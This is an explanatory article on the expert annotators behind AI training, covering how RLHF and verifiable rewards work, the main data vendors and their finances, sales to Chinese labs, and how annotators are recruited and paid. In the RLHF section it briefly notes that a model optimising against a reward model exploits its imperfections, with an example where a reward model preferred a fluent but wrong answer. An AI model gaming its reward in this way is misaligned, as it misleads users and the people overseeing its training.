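# Expert annotators: who supplies the human feedback that trains frontier AI models

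## What annotators produce and how it trains a model

Expert annotators are specialists, such as mathematicians, physicians, lawyers and engineers, whom AI developers pay to help train and test their models. An annotator is anyone paid to write, compare, correct or score material for this purpose. Annotators count as experts when the developer wanted a tested or certified skill, such as one shown by an olympiad medal, a doctorate or a professional licence. Most experts find this work through data vendors, companies that recruit annotators and sell their output to developers. A dataset's annotator pool is everyone whose judgements go into it.

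Annotators' work comes late in the making of a model. A large language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. It can then continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The difference comes from post-training, the training that follows pre-training and shapes how a model answers and acts.

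According to Lambert, a model learns in three ways during post-training: it imitates example answers, learns from people's preferences, and practises on tasks that a program can mark. Annotators supply material for all three.

| What annotators make | What it is | What the developer does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model answers, or demonstrations | An answer to a prompt, written from scratch | Trains the model to imitate it, token by token |
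| Preference comparisons | A judgement of which of two model answers is better | Trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score |
| Corrections | A repaired version of a faulty model answer | Uses it as a demonstration, or pairs it with the faulty version as a comparison |
| Problems with reference answers | A question and its trusted answer | Has a program check the model's answer against it |
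| Rubrics | A list of weighted criteria for one task | Has a person or a model score answers by the list |
| Environments | A simulated workplace or software setting with automatic scoring | Lets the model attempt tasks there and trains on the scores |
| Evaluation scores | Ratings of a model's answers | Compares models and decides what to fix |

### From one comparison to a trained model

Developers ask for comparisons partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Another reason is that tone, tact and caution have no single correct answer to write down, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey for statisticians.

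One example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and a current source is worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. It doesn't include the reason for the preference, such as whether the answer was correct, careful or longer, so the reward model has to learn that from thousands of other pairs.

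A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, r. The link between these numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two scores are equal, the gap is 0 and the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. A reward of 4.2 therefore has meaning only relative to other scores.

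The reward model's scores are close to arbitrary when training starts. Suppose it scores the Zuma answer one point above the Ramaphosa answer, which the annotator chose. That gap gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 27%. The training procedure computes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, here 1.31, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to lower the loss. Once the Ramaphosa answer scores one point higher, the loss is down to 0.31 and further adjustments widen the gap much more slowly. Over many pairs, the scores converge on the values that best predict the annotators' choices.

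*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed early account of this process. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To save time, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, so rankings on about 33,000 prompts produced several times as many comparisons. The reward models learned preferences that largely carried over to other annotators. In a test that split the annotators into five groups, a reward model predicted the choices of the annotators it had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of a left-out group 69.6% of the time.

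Next comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The language model writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure shifts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator reads these answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all and ran 256,000 such trials, roughly eight answers per prompt. The annotators' earlier judgements reach every one of them through the reward model. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, adjusts the language model on the winning and losing answers themselves.)

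A reward model is an imperfect copy of its annotators, and a language model that chases its score will find the imperfections. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that entered this stage:

reward = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. At that value, an answer that has become a thousand times more likely than it was at the start loses about 0.14 points. The change is worthwhile only if the reward model's score for that answer exceeds its scores for the alternatives by more than that.

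The penalty limits the damage from a bad score but does not correct the score. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from Anthropic in which a user asks for help understanding how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer is long, fluent and wrong, giving the number of electors as 270 (there are 538) and the number needed to win as 250 (it is 270). Anthropic's reward model strongly favoured the wrong answer. The test was not quite fair, because researchers had written that answer by hand and the reward model had trained only on text from models. On ordinary pairs, the same team found that scores learned from helpfulness data tracked annotators' choices very closely, in the proportions that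 the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. But such scores are reliable only to the extent that annotators notice errors.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks can be scored without predicting a preference. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's final line with it and return 1 or 0. Software tests do the same for code, and a short program can check whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. Such a score is called a verifiable reward. It replaces r in reinforcement learning, so training on these tasks needs no reward model or Bradley–Terry formula.

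A preference comparison shows only which of two answers is better, and both may be wrong. A verifiable reward scores each answer on its own for correctness, but it doesn't measure whether a correct answer is also clear or kind. It also moves the annotator's work earlier. Instead of judging the model's answers one by one, annotators have to write the problem and get the reference answer right, because a wrong reference answer penalizes every correct solution for as long as the problem stays in use.

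The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from late 2024, when Lambert and his colleagues used it for Tülu 3. Their run used only about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made the method central to training its R1 model, repeating reasoning problems until performance levelled off. It still finished with a round that combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on general preferences. Much professional work falls between tasks with verifiable answers and matters of general preference. A legal memo, for example, has no answer key, but any competent lawyer would require it to contain certain things. Rubrics are an attempt to score such work.

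### How early projects chose annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. In a screening test, OpenAI's researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and ranking model answers, with a soft cut-off of 75% for both. They also graded candidates' own answers to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale, looking for an average of six, and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. The test did not cover professional or scientific knowledge. Of the 19 annotators who answered a later survey, about half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, a little over a third had a master's, and none had a doctorate.

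At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues invited American workers with a "master" rating on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to hold conversations with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. About 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well and asked interesting things would also judge replies well. They did not filter workers by how often they agreed with the researchers. When they later measured this agreement, it was only about 63% of comparisons, which they called poor.

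Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, interprets the two projects as having different ideas of what an annotator is for. OpenAI's annotators applied the researchers' own judgement to cases that the researchers had no time to decide, so any disagreement with the researchers counted as the annotator's mistake. Anthropic's annotators supplied evidence that the researchers did not already have. Coyne finds neither project entirely consistent. OpenAI's question about cultural groups, for example, looks like a search for independent knowledge. But the distinction matters a lot when the annotator is an expert. A developer who hires a cardiologist to judge answers about heart disease is mostly paying for judgements that its own staff could not make, and it has little reason to discard them because the staff disagree.

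It is hard to tell from OpenAI's publications how its practice changed afterwards. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, found no comparable information on how annotators were hired for GPT-4 or later work.

### Why easy tasks ran out

An attentive person with no special training could do the early tasks well, but the models of the time could not. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues wanted tasks "as intuitive and familiar as possible" because they thought human feedback helps most where people have strong intuitions that are hard to put into rules. OpenAI's sample prompts include requests for a story about a bear who befriends a seal and for ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for a career. The demonstrations its contractors wrote for their own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer.

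That advantage did not last. In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared their best model's replies with example replies by professional writers they had hired, and crowdworkers preferred the model's about 57% of the time. They warn against reading much into the figure, which may not carry over to real tasks. The later change in training practice is stronger evidence. Lambert recounts that soon after ChatGPT appeared, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples was among the best available for teaching a model to follow instructions. Within a couple of years, the better sets were far larger and mostly machine-generated. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, largely from other models. Models of GPT-4's generation also became consistent enough to judge answers, so AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human annotator, could take over many routine comparisons.

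The comparisons left for people got harder at the same time. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were worse at predicting annotators' choices when both answers were good. They offer three reasons. Telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the training data held few excellent answers, and two excellent answers naturally have similar scores. Only the first reason is about skill, so the result does not prove that better-qualified annotators would have fixed the problem. Still, the researchers did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often chose replies with broken web links, which they could have caught with one click. Finding a flaw in the ninth step of a proof is much harder. Although judging an answer is easier than writing one, the annotator still has to be able to follow it.

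Models have replaced human annotators in some tasks more than others. By Lambert's account, machine-made demonstrations have largely replaced human ones, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that machine-made preferences perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and how much of each they use is not public. Tests of what models can do still need people to write the questions and establish the right answers. People are therefore still needed where models are unreliable or where somebody has to establish what is true, and as models improve, fewer people are qualified to do this work. Qualified annotators are already scarce. Lambert, who has bought such data, reports that buyers have to book work in mathematical reasoning and coding weeks ahead.

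## The companies that buy and sell expert feedback

A developer that needs fifty tax lawyers for three weeks usually hires a data vendor to find and test them, run the project and deliver the finished data. The vendor keeps a share of the developer's payment and passes the rest to the annotators, most of whom work as contractors.

Developers often place an order because their model does something badly. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation from November 2026, gives the example of a model that makes ugly slides. The vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint in which the model can practise, hires management consultants and professional designers to write a rubric for good slides, and sells the copy and the rubric together as an environment. Coding environments can need less expert work. The vendor buys a company's code and the record of its past bugs and fixes, and the developer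 checks whether its model can find the fixes the company's engineers made.

The simplest product is access to people, where the customer writes the tasks and checks the answers. For a managed dataset, the vendor also designs the tasks and supervises the work. Environments are the most elaborate product. Many vendors now sell all three.

### The main vendors

Prolific, a British company, comes closest to selling only access to people. It began by finding participants for academic studies, and PRISM, the preference dataset in the Zuma example, recruited its participants through Prolific. Toloka started as a marketplace for small online tasks inside the Russian search company Yandex. It has since separated from Yandex and now also sells managed datasets made by specialists. Scale AI first became known for labelling images for self-driving cars. Its platform Outlier recruits freelancers, many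 of them with degrees in a particular field, to write and judge model answers.

Surge AI mostly sells managed work. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, describes it as competing on quality, but adds that there is less public evidence about Surge than about some of its rivals. Turing grew out of a business that supplied software engineers and now builds on that base to sell training data. Handshake was a job site for college graduates for about a decade before it began offering the same graduates to AI developers in 2025.

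By its own account, Mercor has grown fastest. It started in 2023 as a recruiter that matched freelance programmers in India with American companies, then moved to doctors, lawyers and other professionals. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Foody, says its network has more than five million experts. Mercor has also moved into environments. In 2026 it bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI systems to practise in.

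### How to read the revenue claims

These companies are private, so most public information about their finances comes from executives' posts, leaked documents and unnamed sources. Vendors usually quote gross revenue, which is everything customers pay, including the annotators' share. Mercor passes a significant part of this money to its experts and earns a flat percentage fee (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Zeff reported in *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* that Mercor defends quoting gross revenue by saying that audit firms recommend it and that Surge and Scale do it too. This may well be correct accounting, since a company that takes responsibility for a service can generally book the whole payment, while a broker books only its commission. But it makes a vendor's revenue hard to compare with a software company's, because a software company has no such payments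 to pass on.

Vendors also often quote a run rate, which is revenue from a recent period, often a single month, scaled up to a year. Mercor's gross run rate reached $2 billion in June 2026, or about $167 million a month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. Its gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents that The Information saw. Customers therefore paid Mercor about $975 million over the eighteen months to June, less than half the $2 billion run rate.

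If annotators receive 60–70% of what customers pay, then at a gross run rate of $2 billion they get $1.2–1.4 billion a year and Mercor keeps $600–800 million. That percentage is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, wrote in spring 2026 that Mercor paid its contractors over $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year, and that its run rate had recently reached $1 billion. Those figures give a share of 55%. The daily figure is a minimum and may be the older of the two, so the true share could easily be higher. Mercor also pays its own staff and computing costs out of what it keeps, so that amount is not profit. Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries.

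The $2 billion figure is out of date. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* quotes a November 2026 post in which Foody claimed a gross run rate of $3 billion, based on $250 million of sales in the latest month. On the same assumption, Mercor would keep $0.9–1.2 billion of that. Investors had just invested at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. This valuation is about seven times the gross run rate and 17 to 22 times the part Mercor would keep.

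If the five million experts shared $2.1 billion a year equally, each would earn $420. Most of them can't be working regularly for Mercor, so the figure is probably a count of people who have signed up.

Two people familiar with Handshake's finances told The Information that its gross run rate from AI training had risen to nearly $1 billion in 2026. The run rate was $550 million in January and, a year before the report, no more than $10 million.

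| Company | Figure | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor | $614 million gross revenue, first half of 2026 | Company documents seen by The Information |
| Mercor | $2 billion gross run rate, June 2026 | Press report, no source named for the figure (Asianet Newsable) |
| Mercor | $3 billion gross run rate, November 2026 | Its chief executive, quoted by NDTV |
| Mercor | $20 billion valuation, November 2026 | Terms of a completed funding round, announced by Foody |
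| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion gross run rate, 2026 | Two unnamed people (The Information) |
| Scale AI | About $29 billion valuation, June 2025 | Implied by the price Meta paid (NDTV) |
| Surge AI | About $24 billion valuation, 2026 | Estimate by Forbes (NDTV) |

Estimates of what developers spend are rougher still. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, September 2025) put it at roughly $1 billion a year for each of the leading AI laboratories. That may well be too low by now, since the latest run rates of Mercor and Handshake alone add up to nearly $4 billion, before any spending at Surge, Scale or Turing.

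### A few buyers and many sellers

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The rest, about $55 million, came from other customers. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer laboratories such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

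The main reason is that few organizations train such models, and those that do have enormous budgets. A hospital group or a bank might want its own medical or financial rubrics, but until recently it had no model to train with them. Foody expects this to change as businesses adapt freely available models to their own work. He says Mercor has over 100 customers, more than twice as many as a year earlier, but he gave no newer breakdown of how much revenue comes from each.

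Nvidia is outside the usual group of buyers. The chipmaker develops a family of open models called Nemotron, and Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter for data from legal, financial and scientific experts. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reported talks about an investment, and by November Nvidia was among the backers of Mercor's $20 billion round.

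While a vendor depends on a few customers, those customers have dozens of vendors to choose from. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, argues that these startups have no lasting defence against competitors, and reports that some laboratories, such as Anthropic, have tried many of them. Handshake's rise from almost nothing to nearly $1 billion in a year supports her. A laboratory that can send so much work to a newcomer so quickly can take it away from an established vendor just as fast. Chinese buyers have become choosier too. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the data business, model developers there now train with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helped, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. (Whether demand for expert work will last is a separate matter, which depends on what it adds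 to a model.)

### What happens when a vendor serves rivals

The same few competing laboratories buy from the same vendors, so each large vendor learns a lot about several of these competitors. An order for a thousand tasks in tax law shows that a laboratory thinks its model is weak there, and the instructions to annotators show how the laboratory defines a good answer.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other key staff. Reuters reported on 13 June that Google, which was Scale's largest customer and competes with Meta in building models, planned to stop working with Scale. Buteau, who cites that report, explains that rival laboratories feared leaks of technical and strategic information, and concludes that neutrality is now part of what suppliers sell.

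Other vendors probably gained when customers left Scale. Mercor's run rate grew from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million in September, and SiliconANGLE suggested that these departures may have been part of the reason. The timing fits, but demand for expert data was also rising, and nobody has published figures that separate the two causes. Some customers stayed with Scale, including Nvidia, which was still buying data from it in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable.

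On 30 March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter writes that the data allegedly included candidates' profiles and personal information, video interviews with experts, source code and other confidential material. The seller reportedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. Kannegieter cautions that it was unclear how much training data the hackers had, as opposed to information about people.

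Within days, Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, reportedly because the breach might have exposed how AI laboratories develop their models. A class action followed. But there is no sign that customers left Mercor as they had reportedly left Scale. Mercor's gross run rate doubled between early 2026 and June, and it still named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to investors as top customers. One plausible explanation is that a vendor can fix its security, while Scale could not change Meta's part-ownership of the company.

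### Why annotators may not know whose model they train

Secrecy between laboratories extends to the annotators. *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* describes a former investment banker named Hogle who works for a heating and air-conditioning firm with 14 employees. For the vendor micro1, he invents tedious office tasks such as processing invoices or running payroll, gives them to several AI models, and ranks the models on speed, efficiency and accuracy. He doesn't know whose models they are, because micro1 removes the names.

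This is one person's account, and it does not give micro1's reasons. A vendor may hide the models' names to make the comparison fairer, since an annotator who knows that one answer came from a famous model may rate it more kindly. The reasons for hiding the client's name are probably commercial. Thousands of contractors see the tasks, and any of them could tell a journalist or a competitor what a named laboratory is working on. Vendors also have some interest in keeping clients and experts apart, since the two could otherwise do business without paying the vendor's fee.

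Not knowing the client is a problem for annotators who care where their work goes. A physician who would happily help one developer but refuse another can't make that choice. Even an annotator who knows the first buyer may not hear about later ones.

### Resale and the Chinese laboratories

Vendors have good reasons to sell the same dataset or environment to more than one buyer. Another copy costs almost nothing to supply, and ChinaTalk points out that the product's value falls as models improve, so a vendor does best by selling it widely and soon. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, an article in Forbes's Bosnian edition, describes these ready-made datasets as especially profitable. According to ChinaTalk, an American laboratory may have to pay four or five times as much for exclusive access.

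Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Some later accounts date the figure to November, when ChinaTalk published its own investigation. *The $500M Side Door*, an issue of the newsletter Roko's Basilisk about the Forbes article, traces the figure to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is a second-hand estimate, and nobody has published invoices or accounts that add up to it. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that the figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for environments.

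The amounts reported for individual vendors account for only a small part of the estimated total. AfterQuery, a smaller American vendor, reportedly gets half of its $100 million annual run rate from Chinese customers. Forbes put Mercor's Chinese business at about 2% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or perhaps $30 million a year. If the estimate is right, Surge, Turing and others must together sell more than $400 million a year to Chinese laboratories. That is possible, but no published figures confirm it.

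The evidence that American vendors sell to Chinese laboratories is stronger than the evidence of how much they sell. The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with those laboratories, and had access to data showing that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. The evidence for the other companies varies, and the list does not establish that all nine sold environments. ChinaTalk also reported that Tencent had looked for cybersecurity data to buy at a conference in Seoul. It warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but did not establish that any reported sale involved such environments.

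In December, Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese clients. Куликова, citing Forbes in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of micro1 and Scale AI had criticized these sales, and that the chief executive put them at less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The drop from 2% to under 1% need not mean that Mercor sells less to China, since 1% of a $3 billion run rate is also $30 million a year. Mercor seems to want more of this business. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say it will open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as clients.

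Developers waste time and computing power on environments with bugs or badly written rubrics. A Chinese laboratory can avoid much of that waste by buying environments that an American laboratory has already tried. Exclusive contracts only partly prevent this, because a vendor that can't resell its copy of PowerPoint still knows which mistakes to avoid when it builds another.

American export controls restrict advanced chips but not this kind of data. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, published an argument for barring American data companies from selling to Chinese AI developers, on the grounds that good training data is the scarcest ingredient of AI and that American expertise should not aid Chinese progress. Scale AI gave up a deal with ByteDance in 2024 over national security concerns, but its competitors kept selling. Sean Cai, a consultant on AI data, told Forbes that restrictions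 would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own networks of experts. He seems to assume that vendors need many buyers to keep prices affordable for smaller ones.

A ban would also push Chinese laboratories towards domestic suppliers, which are growing quickly. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was in talks in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba as the rumoured lead investor. People in the industry told Huxiu that Chinese buyers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430) for one record of how a user worked through a task, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work. It is unclear how well these suppliers could replace American ones.

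### Hiring experts directly

A laboratory worried about leaks can hire its own experts. OpenAI came close to this with InstructGPT, when its own researchers screened the 40 or so contractors. Nvidia now runs its own data operation and also buys from Mercor, Turing and Scale.

Direct hiring keeps the tasks and instructions inside the company. It also lets researchers talk to the annotators, so a cardiologist who thinks a question is badly worded can tell the researcher who will train a model on the answer. And it saves the vendor's fee. If annotators receive 60–70% of what a customer pays, a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year through vendors could save at most $300–400 million. The real saving would be much smaller, because the laboratory would have to pay for its own recruiters, tests, project managers and payroll.

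A laboratory can manage forty contractors itself, but recruiting across many occupations is harder. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, and a laboratory may need a few dozen people from one of them this month and none the next. A vendor can move those people to another client's project, while a laboratory would have to keep paying them or let them go and recruit again later. It would also have to do without what the vendor has learned from other clients. Laboratories don't want their own lessons passed on to competitors, but they benefit from what an experienced vendor has learned on competitors' projects.

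## How experts are recruited, tested, paid and contracted

A vendor that offers a laboratory fifty cardiologists may be calling them experts for any of three reasons. They may hold a credential, such as a medical licence. They may have passed a test of skill, such as a set of hard questions about heart disease. Or they may judge model answers reliably, which means their scores are close to those of careful specialists and they would give the same answer the same score a week later.

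Vendors mostly advertise credentials. Scale AI's customer page, *Expert AI Training Data*, lists alumni of every Ivy League university and employees of more than 60% of the Fortune 500, but gives no figures on how accurately these people grade. Credentials are easier for customers to understand than accuracy, which depends on the task and takes effort to measure. Scale also uses the word "expert" loosely. Its freelance platform Outlier has over 900,000 registered "experts", according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación. Scale AI's *Meet the Data Contributors Powering the AI Revolution* reports that 79% of the company's American contributors had a bachelor's degree and that 8% of those, or about 6% of the total, had a doctorate.

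Suppose a cardiologist and a medical secretary both score a model's reply to a man who has had chest pain for twenty minutes. The rubric gives five points for telling him to call an ambulance at once and subtracts two for recommending a dose of any drug without asking what else he takes. The cardiologist could have written a better reply herself, but this is the hundredth she has scored this evening. The opening is right and the tone is confident, so she gives it five. The secretary reads to the end, sees that the last paragraph recommends a dose of a blood-pressure drug without asking what else he takes, and correctly gives the reply three.

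The secretary could do this only because somebody with medical knowledge had put the dose in the rubric. If the reply had contained a danger the rubric left out, she would probably have missed it, while the cardiologist might have caught it on a better day. Medical knowledge matters most for writing the tasks and rubrics, and for judging answers without a rubric. Applying a clear rubric depends more on patience and consistency.

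The two early projects offer a little evidence on which kind of selection works. Anthropic chose its workers mainly for their conversations and later found that they often disagreed with its researchers, whereas OpenAI tested its InstructGPT contractors for such agreement before hiring them. This suggests that the best way to test graders is to have them do some grading. But the two companies used different tasks, agreeing with a researcher is not the same as being right, and neither project was about specialist knowledge. In a better experiment, licensed doctors and people without a licence would score the same medical answers, and both groups would be compared with scores agreed on by a panel of specialists.

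### From the advertisement to the first project

Tasha Kozak, a public school social worker in Tampa, came across Mercor on LinkedIn in the summer of 2025. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes her interview, in which an AI agent asked about her work. When she told the agent about a family she had helped, it asked her to say more about the parent, much as her human supervisors would have. Two weeks later she was working on her first tasks.

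Many people join these companies through a referral from someone who already works there. Mercor pays a $250 bonus for a successful referral, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that this has contributed to a flood of job posts on LinkedIn and to mistaken suspicions that the company is a scam. Outlier's recruiters also write to people directly. One contacted the journalist Carla McCanna in December 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025). Another journalist, Emilie Friedlander, received four LinkedIn messages about Outlier in early 2024. Inc.'s *'It's a Scam.' Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI's Subsidiary* reports that the offered rate rose from $21 an hour to $40, then fell to $25.

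Real job offers can be hard to tell from fake ones. A magazine article excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* describes a woman called Katya, who saw a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles promising copywriting work from $45 an hour. She thought it looked like a scam but clicked because she was desperate.

An interview like Kozak's can show that an applicant has done a job and can discuss it in detail, but not whether she would score model answers consistently. Mercor also has a small percentage of applicants share their screens to show their work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports a claimed acceptance rate of 1–2% in this kind of hiring, and anecdotes of platforms rejecting people with doctorates. If the anecdotes are true, the platforms' tests measure something other than credentials, but not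 necessarily skill at grading. A short paid trial, in which applicants score answers that specialists have already scored, would test that skill more directly.

Five applicants and workers have sued Mercor in a proposed class action, partly over its automated interviews, Bloomberg Law reports. That part of the suit relies on a 2020 Illinois law that requires employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent.

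Outlier seems to ask for less at the start. A Spanish contributor told La Nación that he uploaded his CV, gave his LinkedIn profile, answered some questions and verified his identity. Outlier uses an outside company, Persona, to check identities by comparing documents with scans of the applicant's face. Another contributor said she had gone through this check seven or eight times in two years.

Outlier has some reason to keep checking. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European Outlier accounts, where sellers promise buyers more than $1,000 a week. Since pay depends partly on location, a person in a low-paid country can gain a lot by working through a German's account. The customer may then receive medical or legal judgements from someone whose knowledge nobody tested.

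New Mercor contractors have to install time-tracking software before they start work. Members of a Reddit forum complained in 2024 that onboarding at Outlier took days.

The work is divided into small tasks. Kozak belongs to a team of 40 that writes tasks about fictional cases, such as summarizing the development of a pupil who needs a special education plan. Another team reviews the model's answers. On one kind of Outlier project, the contributor writes prompts on a set topic, and at least one of the model's two answers must contain an error. The contributor then rates both answers and picks the better one. Finding an error takes longer as models improve, and if the platform pays for a fixed amount of time per task, any time beyond that is unpaid.

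Outlier's terms let it hold payments while it investigates a task, keep "some or all amounts accrued" if it finds a violation, and deactivate an account "immediately without prior notice for any reason" (quoted in Cook, *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*).

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Most public figures on pay come from advertisements. Bloomberg's examples from October 2026, relayed by the payments news site PYMNTS, include $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. In November, the Yale sociologist Julián Posada compared Outlier's rates across countries in a Rest of World magazine essay, which the news site Infobae summarized.

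| Work | Advertised hourly rate | Vendor | Date | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | Not named | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Dermatologist | Up to $250 | Mercor | Around the end of 2025 | Mint |
| Physician in the United States | Up to $180 | Outlier | November 2026 | Infobae |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | Not named | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
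| Poet | Up to $150 | Mercor | Around the end of 2025 | Mint |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | Not named | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Video editor | Up to $45 | Mercor | 2025 | Mint |
| Swahili-language work in Tanzania | Up to $12.50 | Outlier | November 2026 | Infobae |
| Tagalog-language work in the Philippines | Up to $7.50 | Outlier | November 2026 | Infobae |

The American physician's maximum pay is 24 times the maximum for Tagalog work in the Philippines, but the jobs differ. The physician designs difficult heart cases and checks AI-written reports, while the Filipino contributor is hired for a language. Infobae distinguishes the two kinds of work, but Cook presents the gap as unequal pay for the same work. Isolating the effect of country would require comparing an American cardiologist with a Filipino cardiologist on the same project, and Posada's figures include no such pair. Location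 does matter to some degree, because Scale lists it among the factors that determine pay.

Advertised maximums also leave out how many people get the top rate and how many hours of work there are. The best measurements of actual earnings come from a study of 35 Outlier workers in 12 European countries. DiPLab, a Paris group that studies the human work behind AI, and Reversing.Works, which reverse-engineers platforms' software, published it in October 2026. According to La Nación, more than half of the workers were under 30 and nearly all had a bachelor's or master's degree. They earned an average of €1,214 (about $1,400) a month from the platform, which an American physician at Outlier's top rate would make in eight hours.

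Individual pay ranged from about €100 to more than €4,000 a month. These amounts can't be converted to hourly pay without knowing how many hours each person worked. The sample is also small, and the people in it agreed to share their computers' network traffic with researchers, so they may differ from other Outlier workers. Many of them got between 70% and 100% of their income from Outlier.

*Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) reports that the study accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work. Scale calls the study's claims unfounded and inaccurate. In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says that contributors know the rate before they accept a task, and that rates reflect skills, project details and location. Both sides could be partly right, because a worker can know what a task pays without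 knowing whether there will be any tasks next week.

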